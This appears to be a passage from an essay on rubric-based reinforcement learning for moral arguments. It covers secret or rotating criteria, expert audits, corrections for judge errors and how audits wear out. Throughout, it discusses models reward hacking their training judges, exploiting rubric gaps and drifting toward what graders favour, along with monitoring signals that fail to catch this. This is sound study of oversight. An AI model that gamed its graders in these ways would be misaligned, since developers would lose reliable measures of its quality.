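*DR Tulu*'s rule for keeping criteria resembles the reweighting that did badly in *Rubric Dropout*, since both emphasize criteria on which answers differ. The results may differ because *DR Tulu* keeps adding criteria, including penalties for the latest tricks, while the reweighting only shifted emphasis within an existing list. Nobody has tested the two in the same experiment. The rule also deletes criteria for flaws that every answer shares. If all the arguments about Maya claim a false balance between the two sides, a criterion against false balance gives them all the same score, so the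 system deletes it.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords and reweights existing criteria without adding new requirements. In one medical case, a judge gave credit for "considers the patient's location" to an answer that only said guidelines vary by region. "Asks for the patient's location" is harder to satisfy with such a general statement. A rubric for moral arguments could similarly replace "considers an objection" with "explains why the objection fails".

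Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered the model's score by 3.17 points on a medical test and 4.40 on a test of dental images. A fresh model trained on the final rubric achieved only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's improvement on the two tests. Its medical score was 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary training on the original rubric. These are single runs, but they suggest that a rubric revised to correct errors one model makes late in training can work poorly for training a model that hasn't made them yet.

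Fan and Yoon also warn that a rubric revised in response to a model's answers can drift toward rewarding whatever the model already does. They accept a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of stronger judges on separate answers and a reviewer model confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. In ethics, this safeguard would fail if the panel shared the judge's bias toward balanced prose, because revisions that increase the reward for such prose would pass the check.

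### The economics of secret standards

Economists have asked when an employer should keep workers uncertain about what earns a bonus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer wants both done. If the employer publishes a simple bonus for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one.

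Suppose a homeowner instead tells a contractor that a coin toss will decide whether speed earns a bonus of 8 per unit and care 2, or the other way round. A contractor who dislikes risk will put effort into both, to earn something reasonable either way. The homeowner has to pay more overall to make up for the uncertainty, but may still gain from the better balance.

Ederer and colleagues show that a published scheme is better if any of three conditions fails: the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the employer values balance enough, and the worker dislikes risk enough. The first two plausibly hold for moral arguments, because a developer can't easily predict which criteria will be easiest for a model to fake, and good support is worth more alongside good replies to objections.

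The economic case for secrecy depends on the condition about risk. A contractor who cares only about average pay treats the coin toss as a fixed bonus of 5 for each task and still does only the easier one. Reinforcement learning is closer to this contractor, because it raises the average score regardless of how much the score varies. The economic case therefore doesn't explain why dropout helps, and the explanation from noise would need separate support.

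Ederer and colleagues set aside more complicated pay formulas partly because workers find them hard to understand. A model in training doesn't need to understand its reward, so a developer can also reward balance across the criteria directly, for example by giving credit only for complete groups of criteria.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that the right amount of secrecy depends on who has to meet the standard. Suppose police can watch 10 of 100 miles of road and the fine for speeding is 50. If they keep the location secret, speeding costs an average of 5 per mile everywhere. Drivers who gain 3 per mile from speeding will slow down on the whole road, but drivers who gain 8 will speed on all of it. If the police announce the location, both kinds of driver will slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the rest, so secrecy works better for the first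 kind and an announcement works better for the second.

Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test will cover when students find learning hard, and that a vaguer standard works better for more able students. By analogy, a weak model might need a short, fixed list before it learns anything, while a strong one could learn from a broad and unpredictable standard. The dropout results don't clearly follow this pattern. The smallest model did better in medicine with 30% of the criteria dropped than with 50%, but better in science with 50%.

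Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in an institution's error rate when it keeps its decision rule secret. Suppose a bank approves loans at a score of 60 because it expects sound applicants with 55 to raise their scores to 60. One of them guesses from her friends' results that the threshold is 58, raises her score to 58, and the bank turns her down. Since everyone who adjusts aims for the threshold, a small error in guessing it can lead to many wrong decisions. The price of opacity can be negative if wrong guesses happen to offset the rule's own mistakes. In their experiments with loan data it was often substantial, and secrecy most harmed people with few connections to learn from.

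This result applies most directly to people outside a company, such as philosophers, who want to submit arguments to its grader. Those who know someone there would have a better idea of what earns marks, even if others could argue just as well.

### Can people challenge a secret moral standard?

The strongest objection to secret criteria in ethics is that people who disagree with them can't challenge them. A rubric for Maya's case might give points for weighing the company's loss against the child's need. Someone who thinks honesty isn't open to such trade-offs would dispute the assumption that the two can be weighed. If the criteria are secret, that person can't object to the assumption or even know that the grading relies on it. Yet the grader may shape the moral arguments that a widely used model gives to millions of people.

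One reply is that a developer could publish every criterion, its weight and the rule for drawing criteria, but keep the selection secret and draw a new one for each round of training. Jeremy Bentham proposed something similar for civil service examinations in 1830, since candidates who don't know which part of a subject the test will cover have to prepare all of it. Ederer and colleagues also cite the comparison with an exam that has a public syllabus and unseen questions.

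Publishing the pool would reveal little, because the scores already show most of what it rewards. It could also improve the pool, since outside readers might notice that no criterion penalizes digressions before a model starts to exploit that gap. Publishing criteria reserved for a final test would do more harm, because a developer could train a model on them directly. Those criteria have to stay secret until the test is over, so people can challenge them only afterwards.

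Publishing the list of criteria still leaves much of the standard hidden. Two judges can read "answers the objection" differently, so critics would also need to see a sample of arguments with the judge's verdicts and reasons. The weights are hard to debate too, because few people can say whether support should count for 15 points or 20. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests an alternative in which people compare examples and a program finds weights that fit their choices. For instance, preferring argument A to argument B can imply that criteria 3 and 6 together outweigh the four coverage criteria. If no weights fit all of a person's choices, a weighted sum can't represent that person's judgment, which would be a reason to change the formula.

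The reply works less well for criteria that change during training. Fan and Yoon's system revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria in one medical dataset, and systems like *DR Tulu* write new ones for each question as training proceeds. A developer could publish all of them, but few critics would have time to read them, and by then the model would already have trained on them. Critics could more realistically challenge the instructions for writing new criteria and the examples used to check them. For moral arguments, this favours sampling from a stable public pool and revising it openly between training runs, even if continuous revision would catch new tricks sooner.

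## Expert audits kept out of training

Hidden or rotating criteria still produce a score that training pushes upward. In an audit, experts grade a sample of the model's arguments, and the developer uses their verdicts only to decide what to do next, never as part of the reward. The physicians' held-out criteria served a similar purpose in the medical experiments, although a language model applied them. An audit can show when the model has begun to exploit the training grader, but it doesn't make that grader harder to exploit.

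### Running an audit

Suppose a developer trains a model on moral questions for 200 steps and saves a version every 50. Before training starts, the developer sets aside questions that the model will never train on. At each audit, the newest version and the untrained model both answer a fresh batch of these questions. Someone outside the training team removes anything that identifies which model wrote each argument, puts each pair in random order and asks an expert which argument is better.

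Comparing arguments side by side keeps the audits comparable even if the experts grow stricter over several months. Both arguments should answer the same question. The same applies to the arguments a developer uses to check a training judge against experts. In Landesberg's chatbot data, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Differences between requests accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so a judge could look fairly accurate without being good at choosing between two answers.

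With 100 pairs per audit, the results might look like this:

| Training step | Training judge's average score | Experts prefer this version to the untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 62 | 58% |
| 100 | 70 | 61% |
| 150 | 76 | 52% |
| 200 | 81 | 41% |

The judge's score rises throughout, while the experts' approval peaks near step 100 and then falls. The drop from 61% to 52% could easily be chance with so few pairs, but the drop from 61% to 41% probably isn't.

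The developer can't learn much from the gap between the two columns at any one step, because a score of 62 and a preference of 58% aren't on the same scale. Even when two graders use the same scale, one may be more lenient. The weak judge in the medical experiments disagreed with the reference panel on 17% of verdicts before any training. The developer can remove a constant difference of this kind by looking at how each column changes, which leaves the effect of training.

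Some errors in the experts' verdicts grow as the model changes, so they don't cancel out. If the experts share the judge's fondness for a measured tone, both the judge's and the experts' scores will rise as the model adopts it, whether or not its reasoning improves. Experts may also learn to recognise the trained model by its length or formatting, so the comparison is no longer blind. A divergence between the scores can also mislead. If the experts value brevity and the rubric rewards coverage, the model may have moved away from the experts' taste without necessarily getting worse by anyone else's standards.

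If both columns rise, the developer can continue. If they diverge, the safest response is to stop and return to the version from step 100. Before training further, the developer has to find and repair the fault in the grader by reading the arguments that the judge scored highly and the experts rejected. If the judge credited an argument with answering an objection that it never answered, the judge needs work. If the judge's verdicts were right but the argument is still poor, the fault lies in the criteria or the way they are combined. It helps to set the stopping rule before the results come in, since OpenAI knew of its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update and released it anyway.

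### How many pairs it takes

If the two versions are equally good, experts should prefer the older one about half the time. The number of pairs needed to detect a true preference rate p is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. The hours below are based on an assumed ten minutes per argument, or twenty per pair.

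| Experts prefer the older version | Pairs | Expert hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 783 | 261 |
| 60% | 194 | 65 |
| 70% | 47 | 16 |

When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model to the trained medical model on 78.4% of questions. If experts had shared that preference, even the smallest of these audits would have been large enough to detect the decline. A slight decline is expensive to detect, and a developer may reasonably decide not to look for one.

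The calculation assumes that each pair concerns a different question, that one expert judges it and must pick a winner, and that the developer tests the result once. Three experts judging the same 65 pairs don't provide 195 independent verdicts. Ties and careless mistakes both increase the number of pairs needed. If experts pick the wrong argument 10% of the time at random, a true preference of 70% appears as 66%, and detecting it takes 75 pairs instead of 47.

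Repeated audits also raise the chance of a false alarm. With five audits, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Testing each at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 60% preference from 194 to 290.

### Cheaper substitutes for experts

A panel of judges from different model families can grade far more arguments than people can. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three judges from three companies each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. When checked against human experts, each scored only about 80 on a 100-point measure of accuracy. Counting a criterion as failed only when all three judges rejected it gave about the same result.

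These figures come from different measures and different sets of answers, and human experts disagree with one another to a similar degree. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule out that the panel members are making many of the same mistakes. Using three model families protects against one company's quirks, but less so against a preference for balanced-sounding prose if all three share it.

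The same researchers propose a check that needs no outside grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the model in training answers 300 questions ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

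A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. If they later become −1.1 and −1.0, the gap has shrunk to −0.1, and the model now writes in much the same way whether or not it is shown the rubric.

The rubric was a good target by the panel's standards. When the models could see it, the panel gave their answers an average of about 0.81 out of 1 in medicine and 0.67 in science, far above any score they got without it. Even the untrained model reached 0.75 and 0.65 when it could see the rubric.

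In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it, so it did not show when to stop. In medical runs with three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

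The gap can show that a model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for, but not what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model to the trained one. The problem could be worse in ethics if a model that sees a moral rubric responds by listing every consideration on it, because a closing gap would then mean that the model's ordinary arguments were turning into lists. The method also requires a rubric, so it can't monitor training on rubric-free judgment. The evidence comes from one training run per set-up, with other language models' judgments as the standard.

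### Correcting a judge with expert verdicts

Experts can also grade a small sample to measure a judge's errors, after which the judge grades everything else and a formula corrects the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of good arguments that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad ones that it fails:

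true share of good arguments = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose experts' labels show that a judge passes 90% of good arguments and fails 70% of bad ones. If the judge passes 60% of a model's arguments, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Reporting 60% would overstate the model's quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when a judge was substantially biased, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate, while corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time.

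The correction doesn't always save expert time. With 200 expert labels, half on good arguments and half on bad, the 95% interval around that 50% runs from about 41% to 59%, however many arguments the judge grades. If the experts had graded 200 of the model's arguments directly, the interval would have run from 43% to 57%. When half the arguments are good, a judge has to be right about 85% of the time on both good and bad ones before the correction beats direct grading. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct grading on chatbot comparisons, though a small judge was accurate enough on another benchmark. The formula also treats the experts' verdict as the truth and assumes that they agree or have a way to settle disagreements, which is a large assumption in ethics.

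During training, the model may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose the judge originally passed 30% of the model's bad arguments, and training raises that to 60% while the true share of good arguments falls from 50% to 40%. The judge's overall pass rate rises from 60% to 72%. The formula with the old error rates then puts the share of good arguments at 70%, so the developer sees a 20-point improvement when the share actually fell by 10 points.

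Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal between two ordinary models, neither trained against the judge. Fiedler measures a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A biology comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

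A developer therefore needs new expert labels for each version of the model. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's systematic error, then removes that error from the judge's results on a much larger set. If the judge scores the newest version's arguments 8 points higher than the experts do on the shared sample, the developer subtracts 8 from the judge's average score on the rest.

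### How an audit wears out

Expert verdicts influence the model even when they are kept out of the reward. Each time a developer chooses a version or repairs the grader because of an audit, the resulting model fits the auditors' judgments a little better.

Suppose eight saved versions of a model are all exactly as good as the untrained model, and experts compare each of them with it on 100 separate pairs. The most successful version will win about 57 comparisons on average, by chance alone. A developer who picks that version and reports 57% has mistaken luck for progress, and could detect the mistake only by having experts compare the two models on a new set of pairs.

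Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study the same problem in AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a fixed test. They identify two causes of false improvements besides the selection of the luckiest of several candidates. Many rounds of testing make it more likely that some change passes by chance, and later candidates adapt to earlier results on the same test. Their remedy reveals only whether a change was accepted, never its score, and requires stronger evidence as the process continues.

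For one candidate per round and a total error rate of 5%, their rule allows an error probability of 1.25% in the first round and about 0.002% in the fifth, if two changes have been accepted by then. A developer who applied this rule to expert comparisons would need about 235 pairs in the first round and 600 in the fifth to detect a 60% preference with the same 80% power.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on systems that classify types of forest cover, over 200 rounds with up to eight proposed changes in each. Every change their method accepted was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted by other methods were not, and its final systems performed almost as well as the best alternatives. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) had already proposed letting analysts consult held-out data only through an algorithm that restricted what they could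 learn, so that the data stayed useful for testing.

These guarantees cover only chance in the choice of test questions, and they assume the scoring is correct. If every auditor overrates a certain kind of argument, choosing versions by their verdicts will gradually favour that kind even when the questions are new, so the developer needs new auditors as well. The pressure is still far weaker than in training. Picking the best of eight versions is mild best-of-n selection, while each of Mahmoud and colleagues' two main medical runs used about a million graded answers.

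Detailed feedback makes a test unreliable faster than a single verdict does. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated a developer who makes thousands of submissions to four language-model benchmarks and deliberately exploits the feedback. When the feedback was a single overall score, released only for new records, the gap between scores on the reused test and on fresh questions averaged 4.14 points. The gap averaged 8.36 points when the feedback gave task-by-task results for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Ordinary use may be much safer, since an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions, cited by Allouah and Duchi, found little evidence of severe overfitting to hidden tests.

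The developer of a moral grader still needs detailed feedback, because knowing only that experts preferred the old version doesn't show what to repair. One solution is to split the audit. Some experts explain what is wrong with one set of arguments, and the developer uses their comments to repair the grader. Other experts judge a separate set, and the developer learns only which version they preferred.

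### Are philosophers reliable judges?

An expert audit's reliability depends on the auditors' judgment, and philosophers' moral judgments respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which cases are presented. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and others. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

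In their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem concerned a disease expected to kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200 of them, while a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. Some participants instead read the same options worded in terms of deaths, or a similar case about a nuclear accident. In the first such case they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about deaths. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

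Participants also rated two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one. In one version a switch diverts a runaway boxcar towards the victim, and in the other someone pushes or drops the victim into its path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley problems, but the order and wording affected their answers just as much. Unlike in the earlier finding about principles, the order of the cases did not affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

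Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects and found that moral philosophers were also susceptible to framing. Wording a choice in terms of saving or killing had a statistically significant effect only on laypeople, but they acknowledge that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study that followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years. The researchers concluded that their data fit at best the weakest version of the claim that training improves judgments about cases.

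Defenders of philosophical expertise reply that these experiments test the wrong skill. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects that the earlier experiments used cases that philosophers already knew, so philosophers and laypeople weren't doing the same task. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them, for example by discarding those that seem unstable. Kauppinen, in *Who’s Afraid of Trolleys?*, argues that philosophers show their skill when they consider a case alongside related cases and theories, and revise their verdicts in response to criticism. A quick rating of an isolated case doesn't measure these skills.

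The replies are more persuasive for audits than for intuitions about trolleys. Auditors compare arguments, which they can reread and discuss. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite a study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The experts who rated critiques of philosophical texts also gave more similar ratings after discussion. But many moral arguments rest on an intuition about a case, and the experiments do apply to those intuitions.

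Order and wording call for different precautions. If each expert sees the arguments in a random order, order effects add noise but favour neither version on average. But wording is part of the argument, so a model that learns to describe its preferred option in terms of lives saved will benefit in every audit, and adding more experts won't correct the bias. The developer could give some auditors a copy of the argument that describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths. If they rate it much lower than the other auditors rate the original, part of the original's rating came from its wording.

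### Choosing auditors and what to ask them

Auditors who share a moral outlook may reward a model for adopting it. Suppose half the auditors are utilitarians, who prefer the new version 70% of the time, and half are Kantians, who prefer the old one 70% of the time. The combined result is 50%, which looks as if nothing has changed, although the model has probably moved towards utilitarian arguments. The developer should therefore report each group separately, which requires 47 or 194 pairs for each group. A decline that both groups notice is much better evidence that the reasoning has got worse.

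Auditors need to recognise good arguments for conclusions they reject, as well as hold different views. The developer can screen candidates the way it screens judges, by having them grade equally good arguments for opposite conclusions. If a candidate consistently marks down one side, their scores will mostly reflect which conclusions the model reaches, even if they are a good philosopher. The developer shouldn't choose auditors for their agreement with the training judge, since that would select people who share its blind spots.

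Auditors should give their overall preference first, without having seen the training rubric. If they work through the rubric beforehand, they may look for the same features as the judge and overlook the same omissions. After choosing, they can rate the support for the conclusion, the replies to objections and the accuracy of the facts, and name any other faults. The developer then uses the overall preference to decide whether to continue training, and the separate ratings to help work out what to repair. When two auditors disagree, the ratings can also show where.
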